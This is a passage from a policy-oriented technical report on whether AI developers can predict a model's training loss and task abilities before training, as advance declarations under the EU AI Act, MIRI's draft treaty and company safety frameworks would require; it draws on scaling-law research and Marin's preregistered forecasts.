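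The companies later moved away from fixed intervals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU code with the frameworks the companies had in 2025 (version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's).

- Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one reason for a full assessment, and added another: six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also asked staff for informal forecasts of whether further training would change the test results before the next round.
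- OpenAI tied its evaluations to planned releases and to substantial jumps in capability, including in agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that it used only internally.
- Google DeepMind relied on early-warning tests. It set the alarm below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger it before reaching that level, and it could test more often if progress sped up.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version built around risk reports every three to six months. None of the 2025 frameworks required the company to predict a particular model's tier before training and declare it to anyone. The forecasts in them were for deciding when to test again. A company could also change its intervals on its own by publishing a new version, but a party to a treaty could not.

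### Permission and waiting periods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a much stricter system in a draft treaty. *Article IV* of the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. The example developer's run would be 60 times the first limit. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach in about 18 days.

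A government would have to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency, the ISIA, before the run began. The report would contain all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and agency staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency could extend this period any number of times, but governments could appeal against excessive delays.

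Under the draft, the agency would also approve in advance a set of small modifications that the developer could make after its report. The developer would report each one when making it. The agency could ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model, and could order a pause if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The developer would not have to predict those capabilities beforehand.

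For a treaty between rivals, the rules on secrecy are as important as the thresholds. The agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it concluded that a run broke the treaty. It would then give the other parties enough information to judge for themselves. An American company could therefore report its code without automatically sharing it with China, but it would still have to trust the agency's security and reveal far more than the EU asks for.

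In *Article II*, the draft also counts compute differently from the EU. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. MIRI would convert operations to a standard 16-bit format and use the higher of the converted and raw totals. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 8 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format would total 1.6 × 10²⁴ and exceed the limit. Under the EU's method the total would stay at 8 × 10²³, so two governments could agree on a threshold and still disagree about which runs exceed it.

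Waiting periods are another way to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and measures to slow frontier development. The rules would apply to Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, and to its competitors.

The proposed speed limit would legally require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who drew on a Reuters report. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

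This kind of waiting period starts once a model exists, so the company can use the time to test the model and doesn't need to predict its abilities in advance. It doesn't help with protections that must be in place during training. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and officials would then need some idea of what a model is likely to do before the developer finishes it.

### The duties side by side

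| Instrument | What the developer declares | When and to whom | Updates | Predicted tier for the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Expected compute and how it was estimated | To the Commission, within two weeks of knowing the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Must keep tracking compute if the first estimate is below the threshold | No, but may send forecast test scores to contest its class |
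| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk tiers, test points and when the company expects to reach its next tier | To the AI Office, within about five weeks of the notice above | Framework review at least yearly; Model Report usually every six months | No, the forecast is for the company as a whole |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, model reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | To the public and the Office of Emergency Services, mostly at or after release | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries normally every three months | No |
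| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Planned training, security and test results | To the federal government, before and during training | Continuing; quarterly under the proposed rule | No |
| Company frameworks (2025 versions) | Test results compared with the company's own danger levels | Mostly to the company's managers, with published summaries | New tests after large gains in capability or before release | No |
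| MIRI's draft treaty | Training code and expected compute, with access to data | To the ISIA, before training | Reports of small changes; checkpoints on request | No |
| Belfield's proposal | Inputs, security plans and expected capability level | To governments and other trusted parties, before training | Monitoring during training | Yes |

Belfield's proposal is the only entry that includes a predicted capability level for each run, and no government has adopted it. The laws and the draft treaty all cover runs or developers based on compute, sometimes together with company size. The federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 also use both. Quartz (2026) reported that they would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

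### Why the rules rely on compute

According to the AI Act's preamble, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate their computing resources at the outset.

The European Commission gave further reasons for using compute when it set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. It considered it infeasible to list every capability such a model should have and every task it should be able to do. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also wanted a test simple enough for the many smaller companies that have to apply it. It accepted that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and left open the use of benchmarks in future.

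Another reason is the precedent of arms control treaties that limited things inspectors could count. The notes to MIRI's draft cite such treaties, including the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Computing operations are harder to count than missiles, but a training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave evidence. MIRI's draft also has less need for tiers because it bans nearly all large runs, so it doesn't have to distinguish between the models they would produce.

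The AI Act and the 2023 US order both defined their most dangerous class of models by ability but used compute as a substitute for measuring it. The order's compute threshold was to apply only until officials wrote a technical definition, which they never did. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to its threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note in which the Commission ranked a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk.

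A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023, when few models came near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a new figure, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold stays the same, the Commission will receive notices about many models that are no longer among the most advanced, but if it rises, a developer with better methods may build a dangerous model below it and send no notice. A tier defined by ability would not need adjusting each time methods improved, but developers would have to predict a model's tier before training it.

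## How accurately can training loss be predicted?

The loss at the end of pretraining is the easiest to forecast of the measurements a developer could put in an advance declaration. Developers forecast it with a scaling law, a formula they fit to small models and extend to the large one. In the best-documented public case, a forecast registered before training came within 0.2% of the final loss. But a small percentage difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, and the formula is only reliable if the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones.

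### The formula

The most widely used scaling law for pretraining is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The developer estimates the other values from small models.

- E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model could not be sure of the next word, so some loss would remain however large the model and its training data became.
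- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and B and β work in the same way.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula above and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, using a similar amount of compute. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described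 a forecast of that model's final loss, based on runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but OpenAI published the forecast only after it knew the result.

Hoffmann's team made a mistake in its fit. Besiroglu and colleagues reran it in 2024 with data points taken from the paper, and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, as 新智元 recounts in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, the formula gives

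L = 1.817 + 0.117 + 0.101 = 2.035

Most of this loss is irreducible. Doubling the model's size would cut the middle term by 21% but the total by only about 1.2%.

### How Marin forecast the Delphi run

The Marin project trains language models in public and publishes its code, data and training logs. It began at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its engineers. In May 2026 Will Held and colleagues at Marin published Delphi, a set of models they built to test whether small runs could predict a large one.

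A developer can't afford to train its largest model several times to find the best settings, so it needs a rule for deriving them from small models. The Delphi runs followed a recipe that fixed the data mix and gave rules for choosing the training settings at any size. For example, the recipe lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights, for longer runs. It multiplies the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor is about 0.19.

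The team then trained groups of models, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with every model in a group using the same amount of compute. Within each group, the larger models were trained on less text. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, Marin trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on only 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter, compared with 25 tokens per parameter for the largest Delphi model. Comparing models within a group shows how best to divide the group's compute between model size and data, and what loss the best division achieves.

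If the developer always uses the best division, the formula depends only on compute:

L = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

C is the compute and K is another constant. With the corrected values, the exponent is −0.178. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies a curve of this shape to Delphi models after extra training on mathematics. It fits the curve on runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tests it on runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. It also gives a simpler curve without E, which underestimates the loss of very large runs.

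That error can be large. With the corrected values, the full formula gives a loss of 3.19 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.42 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A curve without E through those two points predicts 1.71 at 10²³ FLOP, which is below the irreducible loss. The full formula predicts 2.03.

Marin's own fit did much better. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast for the largest run, of about 10²³ FLOP, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. On the corrected curve, loss falls by about 0.39 between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or about 1% of that improvement.

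### Marin's later forecasts

After Delphi, Marin moved to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The first had 129 billion parameters and used 16 billion of them at a time. Before training, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252. Marin co-founder Percy Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) that the final loss was lower than predicted. The other co-founder, David Hall, wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that it was within 1% of the forecast, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25.

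| Run | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion (all) | 628 billion | 10²³ FLOP | Within 0.2% of the forecast |
| First mixture-of-experts model | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | 10²³ FLOP | Better than the forecast of 2.252, by less than 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Within 1% of its target |
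| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Matching the forecast in early September 2026 |

The 535-billion-parameter run began in August 2026 and finished pretraining on 5 November, as Larry Dial reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). Before it finished, the team publicly forecast its result on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss, again using runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Dial's chart of the run marks two changes to the data mix and two increases in the length of text the model could read at once, so the final loss depends on those changes as well as on the scaling law.

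A lower bound is useful to people who want a good model, but a verifying party mostly needs an upper bound on the model's capability. The 129-billion-parameter model was also better than its forecast, and under a treaty such an error could result in a model being declared in too low a tier.

Marin's forecasts are unusually good evidence because the team published them before it knew the results. But there are only a few, all from one team, and even the 535-billion-parameter run used only about a quarter of the compute that triggers the EU's notification duty. Developers of the most powerful models have more money for small test runs, but they rarely publish forecasts that outsiders can check.

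### What a small error is worth in compute

A 0.2% error sounds negligible, but most of the loss is irreducible, so the error is larger as a share of what training can still improve. The corrected formula can convert it into compute. For a model of the largest Delphi run's size:

1. The predicted loss is 2.035, and 0.2% of that is 0.0041.
2. The part above E is 0.2175. To lower the loss by 0.0041, this part has to fall to 0.2134.
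3. That part shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178), so the developer needs (0.2175/0.2134)^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.11 times as much compute.

A model whose training loss is 0.2% below its forecast therefore has the loss expected of a model trained with 11% more compute. For comparison, the European Commission accepts errors of 30% in estimates of compute.

The same percentage matters more in a larger run, because less of the loss can still be removed. The second column below uses the example developer's model from the first section, which has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. This applies the formula to a far larger run than any Hoffmann's team trained, so the figures are only illustrative.

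| | Largest Delphi run | Example developer's run |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 2.035 | 1.887 |
| Part above E | 0.217 | 0.070 |
| Compute needed for a 0.2% lower loss | 1.11 times as much | 1.37 times as much |
| Compute needed for a 1% lower loss | 1.7 times as much | 5.9 times as much |

The example developer's previous model used a tenth of the new run's compute. A 0.2% error in predicted loss is small compared with the improvement expected from that increase in compute, but a 1% error would cover much of it. In the first section, the same developer declared its loss "give or take 0.02". On this curve, that range would cover losses the developer could have reached with anywhere from a quarter of the planned compute to nearly seven times as much. A declared loss would need a much narrower range to be informative about the model.

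The predicted loss also depends on which fit is used. Hoffmann's original values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 2.013 for the largest Delphi model, about 1% below the corrected prediction. For the example developer's run it predicts 1.810, about 4% below. The two fits use nearly the same data, but their predictions differ more the further they extrapolate. To check a declared loss, a verifying party would need the developer's own small runs, not just a published formula.

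### Poorly tuned small models

Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and a poor choice raises the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how this choice affects scaling laws. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they tried many random combinations of settings and kept the best results.

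With 4 combinations per size, the team saw no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. The team got an accurate law only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries 4 random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The smallest models will often look worse than they would with good settings, which exaggerates the benefit of scale and can make the forecast for a big model too optimistic.

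The choice of which parameters to count mattered less. Researchers disagree about it, but each of the six definitions the team tried produced a reasonable law. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training, a common practice, helped much more, cutting the squared error on the largest models by 98%. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with careful tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a method behaves as it is scaled up.

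Their results also help explain why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed. Later researchers traced the difference to choices that distort results most for small models, including how to count parameters and whether to tune settings separately at each size. According to 新智元, Diogo Almeida, who worked at OpenAI at the time, instead blames a bug in the original work. Either way, the mistake lasted about two years and led developers to train models that were too large for their data. A state that checks a declaration should therefore ask both how well the curve fits the developer's small models and how thoroughly the developer tuned them.

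### New data, new methods and unstable runs

The constants in a scaling law are specific to a particular data mix. Computer code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so a model trained and measured on more code has a lower loss without necessarily being better at anything else. Dial notes that, for this reason, Snowball's loss is not directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model. A developer that changed its training data would therefore need new small runs to refit the constants.

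A better method can also shift the whole curve. Ben Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) reports that Snowball used a tenth of the compute of Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model and beat it on the tests Marin had chosen for that model's launch. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, with about 50 times less compute. A government that applied a curve from older models to Magic's compute would have expected a much weaker model.

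Small runs can reveal an improvement like this if the developer repeats them with the new method. But some improvements barely show at small scale. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that measured the gain only at the smaller scale and assumed it stayed constant would predict too high a loss, and might declare too low a tier.

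Repeated data causes a different problem. The standard formula treats every token as new, but developers that run short of good text may train on the same text several times. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that adding passes and parameters without other changes eventually makes the model overfit, meaning that it learns details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. They restored a smooth power law by making weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, up to 30 times stronger than usual.

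Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add a term for overfitting to the formula:

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes through them, and the other new letters are constants. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero and the term disappears. A developer therefore cannot estimate the size of this term from any number of small runs that use each token only once.

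Finally, a run can become unstable. Marin mostly reused a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters to train its 32-billion-parameter model, but the loss jumped repeatedly, most severely between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. The team had to change the architecture partway through to finish the run. A scaling law describes runs that go well and doesn't give the probability of such a failure.

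Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial and colleagues looked for such problems in small models. In one test, the largest jump in the corrections to part of the model was about 6 times the typical size, which seemed harmless. When they raised one learning rate by 20%, the jump grew to about 60 times the typical size, and at 40% to about 700 times. They changed the design before launch. They also kept close to the architectures of their two previous large runs, which had finished without jumps in loss. That caution made the forecast more reliable, but a developer racing its competitors may be less willing to give up a promising new method.

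### Why a loss forecast does not name a tier

Models with similar losses can differ in ability in important ways. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, only 1.3% lower, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Hall wrote that Marin's careful preparation means that "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting", which is a fair description of the loss but not necessarily of the model's abilities.

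Loss is more informative about capability when developers keep the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that models trained on the same data have matching capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when their size and architecture differ. A developer that expects a new model to reach the same loss as an older one trained on the same data could therefore test the older model and declare its tier for the new one, provided that it plans similar post-training.

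This doesn't work for a model that is expected to reach a lower loss than any before it, because there is no older model to test. The developer would have to predict what abilities the lower loss will bring, and these can change much less smoothly than the loss. In the Delphi suite, scores on exam and programming tests stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even though the models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers.

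## Why is success on tasks harder to predict than loss?

To declare how many of 100 test systems a model will break into, a developer has to predict what score a model with a given loss will get. Researchers have predicted scores to within a point or two on some standard exams and been off by ten points on others. The hardest tasks to forecast are those that small models never complete, because their scores are all zero and show no trend. Many of the abilities that would put a model in tier 3 are probably of this kind.

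### Forecasting in two steps

The usual method is to predict loss from compute, and then task score from loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast the task scores of two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They based the forecasts on 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took 1.3% of the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

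The first step predicts the task loss, L, which is the loss on the correct answers to an exam's questions rather than on ordinary text. It uses the formula for pretraining loss, with new constants for each exam.

The second step turns the task loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The curve starts flat because a weak model guesses, so a small fall in its loss does not change its score. As the loss falls further, the score climbs quickly, then levels off when the model has few wrong answers left to correct.

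These were some of the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Exam | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6% | 84.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5% | 61.9% |

The average error over eight exams was 3.8 points. That average makes scores look a little easier to predict than they are, because the team left out two other exams on which the small models' scores did not rise steadily.

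Both steps contributed to the error on ARC-Challenge. Even with the model's true task loss, the S-shaped curve would have predicted a score about 4.7 points too low. The first step predicted too high a loss, which lowered the predicted score by another 5.7 points.

How much an error in the loss matters depends on where the model sits on the curve. Suppose a developer measures task loss on written solutions to the 100 break-ins, and the curve is

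score = 100/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.8)))

The model breaks into about 1 system whether its loss is 1.30 or 1.25, but lowering the loss from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the number from 38 to 50. A developer that predicted 0.85 and got 0.80 would have declared 38 break-ins for a model that reaches the tier 3 boundary used in the first section. Its loss prediction would have been off by about 6%, and Bhagia's team missed the task loss of its two large models by 5.2% and 6.6% on average.

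The flat part of the curve causes a different problem, because a developer whose small models all score close to zero cannot tell where the steep part begins. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried the two-step method on Marin's Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solve at most about 2% of the problems, and the largest, at 10²³ FLOP, solves 25.9%. The method predicted a flat line near zero from the small models alone and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points.

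Will Held of Marin had avoided this by taking the S-shaped curve from eleven outside models that were already better than the largest Delphi model. A developer training the most capable model has no better models to use. Even with the outside models, van Adrichem and colleagues got poor forecasts, because the largest Delphi model is near the steep part of the curve, where small errors in the loss become large errors in the score.

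### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice exams have a further source of error, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by tracing the calculation from loss to score. The scoring program takes the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, rescales them to add up to 100%, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but the score also depends on whether any of the listed wrong answers has a higher probability.

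Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and three invented models of increasing size:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Loss on "Canberra" | Canberra's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 45% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 35% | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 49% | 1 |

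The loss falls steadily, but the mark goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned to favor large Australian cities, which raises the probability of Sydney as well as Canberra. If the large model had given Sydney 0.45 instead of 0.35, its loss would still be 0.92, but its mark would be 0.

Using more questions does not remove the problem. On an exam of 100 four-choice questions, a model might always give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong answers, it scores 100. If it instead puts 0.5 on a single wrong answer in 60 questions, it scores 40. The average task loss is the same in both cases.

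Schaeffer's team measured the effect on five families of models and twelve exams. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75. After the rescaling step, this was true of only about 40% of the questions, and converting the probabilities into marks weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore it.

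A developer could in principle forecast the probability of each wrong answer too, but nobody has shown that this would work. The team found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together, which might help. But among models that gave the correct answer the same probability, the wrong answers' probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude.

This explanation applies to multiple-choice exams. A test that asks a model to break into a computer has no answer choices, so the second step can fail there for other reasons, possibly including sudden jumps in ability.

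### The same loss on different data

Equal loss is a good guide to equal ability only when the training data are the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs on the Line* by changing one feature of training at a time, across more than 6,000 checkpoints, and checking whether the relation between pretraining loss and task loss changed. Using different training text changed it a great deal, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection changed it slightly.

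Other changes mattered much less. How a model splits text into tokens had a minor effect, while model size, learning rate and the length of text the model could read at once had little or none. Replacing the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with a very different one called Mamba also barely changed the relation.

This result is about task loss, so it does not guarantee equal scores. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, although its task loss followed the curve closely. Lourie and colleagues (2026) compared scores directly, using small models built on two versions of the transformer and trained on the same data. On several easy exams, models with equal loss had similar scores whichever version they used. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites work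 from 2023 in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

When the training data differ, even the choice of text for measuring loss can change which model looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two large web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against loss. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code.

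A treaty that required a predicted loss would therefore need to specify the text on which to measure it, and the verifying party would need to know whether the training data had changed since the developer's last model. The data usually will have changed, since better data is one of the main ways to improve a model. When it has, the older model's task scores are a poor guide to the new model's, even at the same loss.

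### How many tasks are predictable?

Two teams published apparently opposite answers to this question in 2025. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from Samir Gadre and colleagues' *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). As the loss fell, the score improved smoothly and followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

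Gadre's team reported success in predicting the *average* score over many tasks, and left individual tasks to future work. An average is easier to predict because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out. But an average score is of limited use for a treaty, because a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack belongs in tier 3 even if it is mediocre at everything else.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores from compute alone:

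−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 20% at 10²¹ FLOP and α is 0.2. The law then gives 2% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 8% at 10²⁰, 36% at 10²² and 53% at 10²³. At first, each tenfold increase in compute adds more points than the one before, and near the top it adds fewer, so this formula also produces an S-shaped curve.

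| | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models that other teams had trained on several collections of text | 130 runs with one recipe, up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 popular tests |
| Starting point of the forecast | Loss on a chosen text | Compute |
| Small models near chance | Included | Left out of the fit unless they scored at least 5 points above chance |
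| What they checked | Whether scores followed a smooth curve | The error in forecasts for larger runs |
| Result | 18 of 46 tasks did | Average error of 2.0 points, and 5.6 points on GSM8K |

These results are compatible. The 39% is the share of curves with a convenient shape, not a success rate for forecasts. Some tasks that stayed flat and then rose might fit Krajewski's law, which allows for that shape. Krajewski's team also chose widely used tests and excluded models that scored no better than chance, which removed much of the irregularity that Lourie's team counted.

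How task scores change with scale also depends on the training recipe and the test setup. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mix the same and used 20 training tokens per parameter for this law. When they trained a second set of models only on web text from C4, scores on the code and maths tests stayed at chance. Lourie's team found that small differences in testing can have a similar effect. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a second study with its own models and test software. On one of them, a test of common sense, scores rose smoothly in the second study but not in the first, which used fewer answer choices per question.

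Researchers disagree about whether to use loss to predict task success. Krajewski's team found that the two-step method fitted the small models well, but its predictions for the larger ones were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the direct law. Bhagia's team had earlier found that two steps worked better than one on MMLU and HellaSwag. The large models in Bhagia's study had trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, far from the fixed ratio that Krajewski's law assumes.

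A developer forecasting its own model is closer to Krajewski's situation, since it controls the recipe and the tests. But the Apple team only extended its curve to runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. To stay within that range, the example developer, whose planned run is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would need a trial run of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 15% of the compute for the real run, and more than the developer used for its whole previous model.

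### Getting a signal from models that score zero

Krajewski's law requires small models that already do better than chance. If they don't, an ordinary curve fitted to their scores can give very inaccurate predictions. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly every problem, but that model solved 12%.

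Several teams have tried to get around this, all by either making the task easier for small models or replacing the score with a measure that changes earlier.

Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed in 2024 to fine-tune small models on different amounts of data from the task. A model that fails at first may begin to succeed after enough examples, and a stronger model should need fewer. The developer fits a law relating the scores to the amount of data, then uses it to predict how a larger model would score without fine-tuning.

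**Proxy metrics.** Patel and colleagues give the model an expert's solution one token at a time, rather than asking it to solve the problem, and record how well it predicts the next token. For example, they check whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones, and they can give extra weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is uncertain. A model may predict the expert's tokens well even if it could never find the solution itself.

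The team defined 80 such measures. A combination of them ranked 18 models on hard reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The team also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

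This result gives only limited support for advance declaration, because the forecast used checkpoints from the same run, after training had already begun. The tests were also easy, and the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the method can forecast large models' performance from small ones, or whether it works for agents.

Van Adrichem and colleagues show the model part of a worked solution and let it finish. They either reveal the beginning of the solution or hide randomly chosen words throughout. The hint level ranges from 0, where the model sees only the original problem, to 1, where it also sees the whole solution except the final answer. As the hint level rises, even models that score zero on the original problems begin to succeed, and their scores rise smoothly.

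The forecast estimates how much extra compute can replace a hint, meaning a part of the solution given to the model. Suppose a 10¹⁹ FLOP model needs three quarters of each solution to solve 5% of the problems, while a 10²⁰ FLOP model needs only half. Ten times the compute has replaced a quarter of the solution. If that pattern continues, a 10²² FLOP model should solve 5% with no hint. If the 10²⁰ FLOP model solves 27% when it is given three quarters of each solution, a 10²³ FLOP model should solve 27% with no hint.

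The team expresses this as a joint law in compute and hint level:

score = max(F, B + (T − B)/(1 + e^(−z))), with z = β₁c + β₂H + β₃

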